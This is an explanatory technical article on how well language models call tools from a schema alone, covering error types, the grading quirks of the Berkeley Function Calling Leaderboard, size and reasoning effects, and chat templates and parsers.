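# How well language models call tools without task-specific training, and what fine-tuning changes

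## What a tool call is, and what counts as zero-shot

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model use other software. A language model produces only text, so it cannot look up today's weather, query a database or make a payment by itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a function and gives the values to pass to it. A program around the model recognises the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Chat assistants that search the web and agents that edit code both work this way.

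Developers would like a general model to call an unfamiliar tool correctly after reading only a description of it, because they could then connect new software by writing a paragraph. Otherwise, somebody has to collect examples and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on those examples. Published results on how well general models call tools from a description alone vary a good deal, partly because studies start from different kinds of model and score the calls differently.

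### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types "What's the weather in Oslo today, in Celsius?" Along with those words the model receives a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool. Here it is in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Weather forecast for a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
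      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]},
      "days": {"type": "integer", "description": "Default is 1."}
    },
    "required": ["city", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The values that a call passes to the tool are its arguments. The model must supply `city` and `unit`. It may leave out `days`, in which case the software assumes 1. A correct call looks like this:

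```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

The surrounding program parses that line, sends the request to a weather service and gets back, say, a temperature of 4 and the word "rain". It appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then writes an ordinary sentence saying that it is 4 °C and raining in Oslo.

The one line of JSON depends on several decisions. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, separates three: whether the request needs a tool, whether the available tool fits, and whether the request contains enough information to fill in the arguments. A mistake in an early decision invalidates everything after it, even if the call is well-formed.

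### How the call can go wrong

| Error | What it looks like in the Oslo example |
|---|---|
| No call | The model replies from memory that Oslo is usually cool at this time of year |
| Unnecessary call | The user asks what "Celsius" means and the model calls `get_weather` |
| Unparseable text | The JSON breaks off after `"city": "Oslo",` |
| Invented tool name | The model calls `get_forecast`, which does not exist |
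| Invented argument name | The model writes `"location": "Oslo"` where the schema has `city` |
| Missing argument | The model gives the city but no unit |
| Wrong type | The model writes `"days": "one"` where the schema requires an integer |
| Right type, wrong value | The model writes `"unit": "fahrenheit"` |

Ordinary software can catch unparseable text, invented names, missing arguments and wrong types by comparing the output with the schema. A wrong value is worse because the call can still run. The call to `get_weather` in Fahrenheit runs without error and returns 39, which the user may read as 39°C. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives a costlier example from a simulated stock-trading tool, where "Sell" in place of "Buy" makes a valid order for the opposite of what the user wanted.

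Published error counts do not always use the same categories. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on 750 single-request items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the most widely used test of this skill. They sorted the failures into six types, which match the table except that invented tool and argument names share a type and there is no "no call" type. A prose answer presumably counts as a syntax error, since it gives the checker nothing to parse. The syntax errors they report on 52% of items for Gemma-3-1b-it, a one-billion-parameter model, may therefore include both broken calls and replies in which the model never attempted a call.

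The missing category, missed calls, can be large. Xu and colleagues do count them, and found that GPT-5.4 left out a required tool on 33.7% of the requests that needed one, compared with 17.1% with faulty arguments. Their test is deliberately hard, but on an easier mix of the same items the rate of missed calls was still 21.6%, well above the rate of argument errors.

### Four kinds of model, one word

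"Zero-shot" means using a tool from its description alone, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the tools in the test. Models trained in quite different ways meet that definition.

An instruction-tuned model without tool practice has learned to follow written instructions after its initial training on raw text, but it first sees a tool-calling format in the prompt. A model with general tool training has also practised many kinds of tool call as part of its ordinary training. A tool-specialised model, such as xLAM-2, has had further training mainly on tool calls, though not necessarily on `get_weather`. A model fine-tuned on examples of `get_weather` itself is no longer working zero-shot, and zero-shot models are usually compared with it.

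In most studies from 2023, "zero-shot" described a model that had not been trained to use tools, because few open models had been. In a Salesforce announcement of an audio version of BFCL, the Berkeley team recalls that in 2022 it could find no open model that handled zero-shot function calling reliably, so it trained its own. By 2026 the word usually describes a model with general tool training. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, passed the tool definitions to all eight of their models through a dedicated field of the programming interface, and a model that comes with such a field has almost certainly been trained to use it. The label is the same in both cases. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of an open-source testing toolkit, lists the benchmark as "0-shot", which describes the prompt but doesn't specify the model's training.

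This changes what a gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned accuracy measures. Write $A_{\text{plain}}$ for the accuracy of a model without tool practice, $A_{\text{general}}$ for one with general tool training and $A_{\text{tuned}}$ for one fine-tuned on the tested tools. Then

$$\text{gap}_{2023} = A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \text{gap}_{2026} = A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{general}}.$$

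On the same test and with the same fine-tuned model, the two gaps differ by $A_{\text{general}} - A_{\text{plain}}$, the gain from the practice developers now give a model before anyone tests it. If the gap shrank from 40 points to 10, that would not show that fine-tuning had become less useful, because the starting model would already have some of the gain.

Data from Yeats and colleagues show that the measured benefit of tool fine-tuning depends heavily on the choice of starting model. Among models of about eight billion parameters, the five classed as instruction-tuned average 85.5% correct and the four classed as tool-finetuned average 85.2%, so specialisation shows no benefit on these figures. But the instruction-tuned group excludes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 53%, below the study's cut-off of 80%. Including it lowers that group's average to 80%. The label "instruction-tuned"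 also doesn't distinguish models with general tool practice from models without it, so we can't tell which of the two gaps the comparison measures.

A model also isn't truly zero-shot if it saw the test items in training. The older BFCL items are public, and *STAR* (2026), a paper on very small tool-calling models, warns that models trained on public datasets may already have seen the items in the benchmark's original single-request part.

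### Three ways of scoring a call

The method that takes the least work is to parse the model's text into a syntax tree and compare it with a reference answer. The tree has the function name at the root, the argument names as branches and the values as leaves. BFCL stores a list of acceptable values for each argument, so a reference could allow both "Oslo" and "Oslo, Norway". *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) states the rule for the current version of BFCL: an answer is correct if and only if its set of calls matches the reference set after the checker lowercases all values and strips punctuation. The method scales to thousands of functions because no tool has to run.

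BFCL's checker can reject a correct call because it differs from the reference. Agarwal and colleagues examined the calls it rejected and found recurring faults. If the reference for the Oslo request listed `days=1` and the model left `days` out, the checker would report a missing argument, even though the weather service would have used the same number by default. The checker also rejected lists with the right items in a different order, and "15 June" where the reference had "15th June". On BFCL's own single-request items, repairing the checker raised GPT-5.3-chat's score only from 84.1% to 86.7%. On xLAM-60K, another collection of tool calls, it raised the same model's score from 17.4% to 82.3%. The repaired checker is more lenient and accepts some differently worded strings based on a similarity score, so a little of the gain may come from accepting wrong calls. Still, a low score from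 the original checker on a dataset other than BFCL may greatly understate how many of the model's calls were correct.

A tester can avoid disputes about spelling by running the call and inspecting the result. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes such a check, which for web services tests whether the interface returns a valid response with the right structure. The Fahrenheit call would pass this check. Execution alone can accept many wrong calls. When Xu and colleagues, while building their benchmark, removed the step that examines the content of calls and results, the rate of wrongly accepted calls rose from 0% to 78%. Execution also needs a working tool, and Agarwal and colleagues ruled out execution for most of their data because the queries involve thousands of interfaces, many of them private.

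For tools that change something, a tester can let the model make all its calls in a simulated environment and then compare the final state with the expected one. This method gives the model credit if it recovers from a failed call. In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which Agarwal and colleagues scored turn by turn, between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included at least one failed call. Comparing final states is not enough when a request should change nothing. For example, the state is the same whether the model looks up the weather or ignores the question. For requests that only read information, BFCL therefore also checks that the results of the reference calls appear among the results of the model's calls.

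Other benchmarks can miss this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from τ²-Bench, a simulated customer service test, in which a user asked to return two orders. The model handed the user to a human agent without returning either order. The task still passed because the unchanged database matched the expected state.

State checks can also be too strict. In a sample of 50 BFCL multi-turn tasks, Vaghasiya and colleagues found 25 official failures, 20 of them for a mismatched state. Some of these mismatches were real omissions, but others involved only punctuation or fields irrelevant to the request. Across 200 BFCL tasks, all with one model, the official verdict differed from that of expert reviewers 40 times, or 20%. These results call for some caution because the same paper introduces a rival benchmark. The 20% is also far more than the 2.6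 points that Agarwal and colleagues recovered on single requests, though the two figures are compatible if most grading errors occur in multi-turn tasks. Either way, a lead of two or three points on BFCL is weak evidence that one model calls tools better than another.

Some newer benchmarks use another language model as the grader. This allows for differences in wording but adds noise. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one such benchmark, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same set-up and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, though some of that spread comes from variation in the tested model's own behaviour.

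### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

BFCL comes from the Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present it as a response to the difficulty of deciding when a call is valid and of gathering varied, realistic functions. According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page, version 1 introduced single requests scored by syntax tree, version 2 added tools contributed by companies and open-source developers, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4 added web search and memory. Version 4 also tests sensitivity to prompt format, but this test doesn't count toward the total score.

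The item counts and weights below follow EvalScope's documentation of version 4.

| Part | Items | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 1,150 | Answer one request, with tools that the benchmark's creators curated | 10% |
| Live | 1,351 | The same, with tools and requests from users | 10% |
| Abstention ("hallucination") | 1,124 | Make no call when no tool fits | 10% |
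| Multi-turn | 800 | Keep calling tools correctly over a conversation | 30% |
| Agentic | 665 | Search the web (200 items) or use a stored memory (465) | 40% |

Single requests make up about half of the items but only a fifth of the score. In a demonstration run in EvalScope's documentation, with just ten items per task, the model qwen-plus got 85% on both single-request parts and 95% on abstention, but 37.5% on multi-turn and 35.8% on the agentic part. Its total is $0.4 \times 35.8 + 0.3 \times 37.5 + 0.1 \times (85 + 85 + 95)$, or about 52%. The 85% is the relevant figure for whether a model can write the Oslo call, rather than the total. Totals from versions 3 and 4 are not comparable, since version 3 had no agentic part.

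The names of the parts can mislead because, within the single-request parts, "parallel" items require several calls but "multiple" items require only one. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that "multiple" refers to the several candidate tools from which the model picks.

A typical abstention item asks for the area of a triangle and offers only a tool that computes body mass index, so the correct output is no call. A model that can hardly call tools will score very well on such items, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found this pattern among the models it compared. An abstention score therefore means little unless it is reported with the model's scores on items that require a call.

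The multi-turn part has four categories of 200 items each: a basic one, one with very long inputs, one in which a necessary tool is missing at first, and one in which the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as the city when asking for the weather. In the last category, the model should ask for the missing detail, but *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) shows that the scorer skips the turn where it should ask and scores the item on the remaining turns. The scorer also skips the corresponding turn in the missing-tool category, so half of the multi-turn items do not directly test the main decision the model has to make.

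BFCL also runs models in two modes. In native function-calling mode, the tool definitions go into a dedicated field, the model's own software converts them to the format used in its training, and the call comes back separate from any prose. The Gorilla page adds "-FC" to the names of models run in this mode. In prompt mode, the definitions go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. *Notation Matters* (2026), which adapted this mode to test other notations, describes a system prompt that explains the format, lists the tools and gives a template for the answer. The model then writes its call as plain text, such as `[get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="celsius")]`, and BFCL parses it.

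A model without tool training can only run in prompt mode, while one with general tool training can often run in either. Yeats and colleagues, like the leaderboard, used native mode where a model supported it and prompt mode elsewhere. A difference between one model's native score and another's prompt score may therefore come from their training or from the output format. Separating the two effects requires running the same model in both modes.

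## How zero-shot accuracy changes with model size

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave an early estimate of how large a model must be before tools help it. They had a language model propose tool calls at many points in ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with those calls inserted. They did this with four GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters and with GPT-J (6.7 billion). The tools were a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. The two smallest models did about as well without tools as with them. Tools began to help at about 775 million parameters, although Wikipedia search already helped below that size, perhaps because it is easy to use.

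That threshold is weak evidence about zero-shot calling now, because the models had been trained to use the same tools and the researchers scored the final answers rather than the calls. Models of that size have also improved. In a 2026 run described below, Qwen3-0.6B, with about 600 million parameters, wrote correct calls for 62% of BFCL's curated single requests.

### Eighteen open models on the same requests

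The August 2026 study by Yeats and colleagues scores the tool calls themselves for 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its 750 items are 400 Python requests with one available tool, 200 Python requests with several tools to choose from, 100 Java requests and 50 JavaScript requests. The table shows the percentage correct, and asterisks mark tool-specialised models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | All items | Python, one tool | Python, several tools | Java | JavaScript |
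|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 1 | 13.7 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 5 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 3.8 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 54 | 62 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 7 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 89.0 | 58 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 53.1 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 57 | 60 |
| granite-3.1-8b | 8 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 57 | 56 |
| granite-3.2-8b | 8 | 83.6 | 91.8 | 88.0 | 54 | 60 |
| Ministral-8B | 8 | 86.9 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 60 | 66 |
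| Hermes-2-Pro* | 8 | 84.3 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 61 | 56 |
| Hermes-3* | 8 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 92.5 | 59 | 56 |
| CoALM-8B* | 8 | 85.9 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 60 | 54 |
| xLAM-2-8b* | 8 | 87.2 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 65 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 88.8 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 60 | 62 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 85.6 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53 | 74 |
| granite-20b-code | 20 | 57.6 | 37.8 | 91.5 | 66 | 64 |
| CoALM-70B* | 70 | 84.8 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 64 | 58 |
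| xLAM-2-70b* | 70 | 89.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 64 | 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 89.5 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 58 | 76 |
| watt-tool-70B* | 70 | 91.2 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 65 | 74 |

Almost all of the improvement comes between 1 and 4 billion parameters, but the evidence for this is a single 1B model. Above 4 billion, accuracy is nearly flat. The models of 7 to 8 billion parameters average 85%, leaving out Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the four 70B models average 89%. A score near 87% on 750 items has a sampling margin of about 2.4 points either way, so many of the differences between individual models are too small to interpret. Of the two product lines with models at both sizes, xLAM-2 gains two points from 8B to 70B and CoALM loses one.

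Other comparisons within a model family show a similar but slightly less flat trend. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, includes a test of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on the first 100 questions of several BFCL categories. The two models did about equally well when a call was needed. The larger one declined irrelevant requests more often, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. *GenesisFunc* (2026) reports steady gains for Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, before any extra tuning, on both of BFCL's single-request parts.

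The errors change more than the totals do. This table gives each type as a percentage of all 750 items.

| Model | Wrong value | Missing argument | Unnecessary call | Invented name | Wrong type | Syntax error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 3.7 | 22.0 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 52.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 9.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
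| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 37.1 | 1.6 |
| granite-3.1-8b | 6.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| granite-3.2-8b | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Hermes-2-Pro* | 5.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Hermes-3* | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| CoALM-8B* | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| xLAM-2-8b* | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
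| Qwen3-8B | 5.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| granite-20b-code | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 31.7 |
| CoALM-70B* | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| xLAM-2-70b* | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| watt-tool-70B* | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Gemma, the one-billion-parameter model, fails mostly through syntax errors or missing arguments, which are rare in most of the larger models. Wrong values occur in about 3% to 9% of calls at every model size. Gemma's rate is only 3.7% because most of its calls fail in other ways first. Among calls that are either correct or wrong only in a value, Gemma has a wrong value in 21%, Qwen3-8B in 6% and Llama-3.3-70B in 5%. By this measure, value errors also fall steeply between one and 8 billion parameters, but they barely change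 between 8 and 70 billion.

Java accuracy is also flat. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters scores between 53% and 66%, and the highest score comes from granite-20b-code, one of the weakest models overall. JavaScript accuracy does seem to improve with size, from an average of 58% at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 71% at 70 billion, but each score is very uncertain because it is based on only 50 items.

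### Specialised and general models of the same size

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the outlier among the 8B models. It got 53% right, while Hermes-3, a tool-specialised model built on the same base, got 84%. Most of the difference comes from type errors, which Llama made on 37% of items and Hermes-3 on 5%. The two models are roughly level on Java and JavaScript, so the gap comes from the Python items. If Llama's mistyped calls contained no other mistakes, converting the types in software, for example by removing the quotation marks around a number, would raise its accuracy to 90%, about the level of the best 70B models.

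Llama-3.1-8B also does poorly on a test that doesn't compare calls with a reference answer. Vaghasiya and colleagues gave six models 70 tasks in simulated environments and let them correct failed calls. Human experts judged that Llama-3.1-8B completed 41 of the tasks, while the other five models completed 64 to 66. BFCL's type checker is therefore probably not the only reason for the model's poor results, though these tasks require more than a single call.

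The general 70B model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scores 89.5%, and the three specialised 70B models score 84.8%, 89.2% and 91.2%. Qwen3-8B, also a general model, beats all four specialised 8B models, so small models can do well without specialisation too. How much specialisation helps probably depends less on a model's size than on the general tool training it has already had. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes practice on whole conversations with real tool results. It also says the developers trained the models of 14 billion parameters and below on the outputs of two much larger ones. Yeats and colleagues warn that the models in their study differ in base model and training data as well as in size.

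The same technical report shows that a small model from one family can score nearly as well as a much larger model from another. On all of BFCL version 3, including multi-turn conversations, Llama-4-Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, scored 52.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B, with its optional reasoning switched off, scored 52.2%. These scores come from Qwen's own runs, supplemented with leaderboard scores for some competitors.

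### How much is the model, and how much the set-up

The score of granite-20b-code is hard to explain as a lack of ability. It answers 92% of Python requests correctly when it has to choose among several tools, but only 38% when there is just one, even though choosing should make the task harder. The model made 238 syntax errors in all. It had 69 failures outside the one-tool items, so at least 169 of its 249 failures on those items must have been syntax errors. Yet a model that can write a valid call when it has several tools can presumably write one when it has a single tool. Yeats and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the model may have replied in prose when it saw only one tool, or written its calls in a form that the software did not recognise.

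The second possibility is that, in native function-calling mode, good calls count as failures because the wrong parser was used. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* describes how the program that serves the model must extract the calls from its raw text, using a parser suited to that model.

Results for the same models in different set-ups show how large such effects can be. Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, also tested small models on BFCL's Python requests with several tools. They compared native mode, BFCL's prompt mode, and their own prompt, which lists the tools as ordinary instructions and asks for a JSON list of calls.

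| Model | Yeats and colleagues | Taheri and colleagues, native mode | Taheri and colleagues, prompt mode | Taheri and colleagues, own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0% | not available | 38.5% | 36.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.5% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Phi-4-mini's score goes from 0% to 88.5% without any change to its size or training, while Qwen3-8B's varies by two points. These results suggest that a high score is fairly informative, because a model can hardly get hundreds of specific calls right by accident, but a low score for a small model may only mean that the model was incompatible with the test software. Gemma-3-1B's 14% is therefore a poor estimate of what a one-billion-parameter model can do. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B gets 88% of these items right in native mode with reasoning switched on.

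Some of the flat Java results may also be due to the test items or the scorer. Taheri and colleagues list frontier models in native mode at only 66% to 78% on curated one-tool requests, but at 85% to 96% when the model must also choose the tool. The harder task could have the higher scores because the one-tool figure is a plain average over Python, Java and JavaScript. For Qwen3-8B in the study by Yeats and colleagues, such an average would be 73%, despite 96% on Python. If the one-tool figure is a plain average, even the strongest models do poorly on Java and JavaScript, which suggests a problem with the items or with how they are scored.

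Taheri and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B with their prompt gets 96% of one-tool requests right, against 73% for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and conclude that a 4B model can outperform much larger ones. But Qwen3-4B gets 75% of these requests right in native mode. The prompt's gain is 21 points in this category and a point or less in the other three curated categories, which is what one would expect if the new prompt's score covered only Python items. They also refined the prompt by repeatedly testing it on BFCL. When the task is to choose among several tools, Qwen3-4B scores 97.5%, which is still impressive for a 4B model but only two points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 95.5%. GPT-5.2 scores 88%.

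### Frontier models on the current version

The most recent outside run on BFCL's single requests covers models released up to July 2026. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, researchers at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 version 4 items with their own scorer. The items include requests that need several calls at once. With ordinary JSON tool calls, the results were:

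| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 81.9% each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% each |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four or five points. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, but some model names distinguish cheaper versions from more expensive ones. GPT-5.4-mini ties with GPT-5.4, GPT-5-nano is five points behind GPT-5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is two to five points behind the larger Claude models except Sonnet 4.6, which it slightly beats. So size also makes little visible difference among frontier models on single requests.

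The table is not a ranking of ability. GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 model, scores ten points below GPT-4o from 2024, but it rose to 82.8% on the same items when it could write its calls as a short Python script instead of JSON. On a separate set of 52 tasks that require up to 20 calls in sequence, it got 96% right with JSON, so it can work out which function to call. It probably fails a quarter of the simple requests because its calls differ from the reference answers in ways that affect the score, or because it doesn't handle requests for several calls the way the test requires.

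The open 8B models in the study by Yeats and colleagues score as high as these frontier models or slightly higher, but that study's items were easier, since every request needed one call and all came from the curated part of BFCL. In both studies, scores cluster in the eighties, and the remaining errors are a mix of real mistakes and scoring disputes. Single requests of this kind no longer separate a good 8B model from a frontier one, though the longer tasks covered later do.

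### Whether reasoning makes up for small size

Qwen3 models can be set to write out their reasoning before they answer, so the same model can be compared with and without it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives total scores for BFCL version 3 from the developer's own runs in native mode in May 2025. Taheri and colleagues tested the four smallest models with their own prompt, and only on the curated single requests.

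| Qwen3 model | Version 3 total, no reasoning | Version 3 total, reasoning | Curated single requests, no reasoning | Curated single requests, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 44.1% | 46.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| 1.7B | 52.2% | 56.6% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 4B | 57.6% | 65.9% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| 8B | 60.2% | 68.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| 14B | 61.5% | 70.4% | | |
| 32B | 63.0% | 70.3% | | |
| 235B | 68.0% | 70.8% | | |

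On the version 3 total, reasoning can make up for a large difference in size. The 4B model with reasoning beats the 32B model without it, and the 8B model with reasoning matches the 235B model without it. Reasoning makes up for less at the smallest size, where the 0.6B model with reasoning still scores below the 1.7B model without it. Reasoning also uses more time and computation per call, which offsets some of the saving from a smaller model.

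On curated single requests, reasoning greatly improves accuracy only for the 0.6B model, probably because the 4B and 8B models have little room to improve. They have more room on the requests that users contributed to BFCL. When these requests came with one tool, reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy from 78.6% to 90.3% and the 8B model's from 73.6% to 87.9%.

Small models usually run on phones or laptops in compressed form, with each weight stored at lower precision. Taheri and colleagues found that compression cut Qwen3-4B with reasoning from 8.0 to 2.5 gigabytes but lowered its accuracy on the curated requests only from 94.1% to 93.5%. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 62.3% to 16.8% without reasoning, but only to 69.2% with reasoning. Gemma-3-12B, which has no reasoning mode, scored 91.7% uncompressed and 92.0% compressed over the three categories with results for both versions. Taheri and colleagues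 report that its overall accuracy dropped from 91.3% to 69.0%, but the 69.0% counts a fourth category, which has no reported result, as zero. They contrast this drop with the Qwen3 results and infer that reasoning protects a model against compression. That may be true at 0.6 billion parameters, but the results for the larger models show no sign of it.

Reasoning before a tool call helps less reliably in models not trained to do it. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested three older small models on BFCL's 200 requests with several tools. Qi cut off each model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), then asked for the call.

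| Reasoning tokens allowed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 29.5% | 40.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 74.5% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 66.5% | 18.0% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 57.5% | 14.0% |

A sentence or so of reasoning helps all three models. The 1.5B model improved because it chose the right tool more often. It picked the wrong tool on 30.5% of requests without reasoning, but on only 1.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning. It didn't get better at filling in arguments, which were wrong in 31% of its calls to the right tool without reasoning and 33% with it.

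Longer reasoning made the Qwen2.5 models less accurate. On one request for weather data, the 1.5B model chose the right function after 32 tokens of reasoning, but after 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which was not on the list of available functions. The Qwen2.5 models always used all the tokens they were allowed, whereas Phi-3-mini often stopped early and lost less accuracy. Qi did not test models with built-in reasoning, and the Qwen3 results suggest that longer reasoning does not cause the same collapse in those models.

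The starting scores in this experiment are suspiciously low, and the 7B model scored below the 1.5B one. *AuditKIT* reports that Qwen2.5-7B got 98 of 100 one-tool requests right in native mode. Those requests are easier, but the contrast suggests that Qi's direct-answer prompt suited the models badly, and that brief reasoning raised scores partly by making up for that prompt.

Training a model to reason does not by itself teach it to call tools. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes scores for models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The 8B Llama version scored 21.5% on BFCL version 3, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.6%. The 32B Qwen version scored 53.5%, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 62.8%. Differences between native and prompt mode may account for some of these gaps, but all the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, up to 70 billion parameters,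 scored below Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning.

Reasoning can prevent a necessary tool call even in a model that usually benefits from it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent acted correctly with reasoning off but failed with it on. In one, the model did a calculation in text instead of running the code tool and confidently reached a wrong answer. In another, it reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without searching.

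## Writing a call that software can read

The program around a model has to find the tool call in the model's text. Phi-4-mini's scores vary widely between set-ups, which suggests how much can go wrong at this step. Finding the call depends on a chat template, which lays out the schema and the conversation as text for the model to continue, and a parser, which searches the model's reply for a call.

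### From schema to prompt

A chat template is a short script that comes with a model and formats conversations the way the model's training conversations were formatted. The template in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for the Qwen3 models, shows the text a model would receive in the Oslo example. The text opens with a special token that marks the start of a turn, followed by the word "system". This turn contains a sentence telling the model that it may call functions, then the schema of `get_weather` between a pair of tags, then an instruction to write each call as a JSON object with the keys `name` and `arguments` between another pair of tags. The user's question follows in its own turn, and the text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

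The model continues from that marker. To call the tool, it has to write the opening tag, the line of JSON, the closing tag and a token that ends the turn. The program stops generation at that last token. The weather report later enters the text as a special kind of user message.

Developers rarely write a tool's schema by hand. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, describes how the library builds a schema from an ordinary Python function. The library reads the function's name, arguments, argument types and written description, and ignores the code inside.

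A chat model needs the template it was trained with. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but mark turns with different tokens, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that using the wrong tokens makes such models drastically worse. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A model without chat training, which Qwen calls a base model, has not learned the template.

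### From the model's text to a call

The parser has to match the notation that the model learned, and there is no common standard. These are some of the notations that NVIDIA lists in the documentation for Dynamo, its software for serving models:

| Models | How they write a call |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3-Instruct, Hermes 2 and 3 | JSON between tags |
| Qwen3.5, Qwen3-Coder | XML, with the function's name in a tag |
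| Phi-4, Phi-4-mini | JSON in brackets after the word `functools` |
| Llama 4 | A Python list of calls |
| Gemma 4 | Its own notation, with special markers around text values |

Notation can change within a product line. DeepSeek's V3, V3.1 and V3.2 each need a different parser. It can also be hard to find out which notation a model uses. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* reports that the Velvet models, one of the families it compares, were reportedly trained for tool calling, but that their parsing style could not be found.

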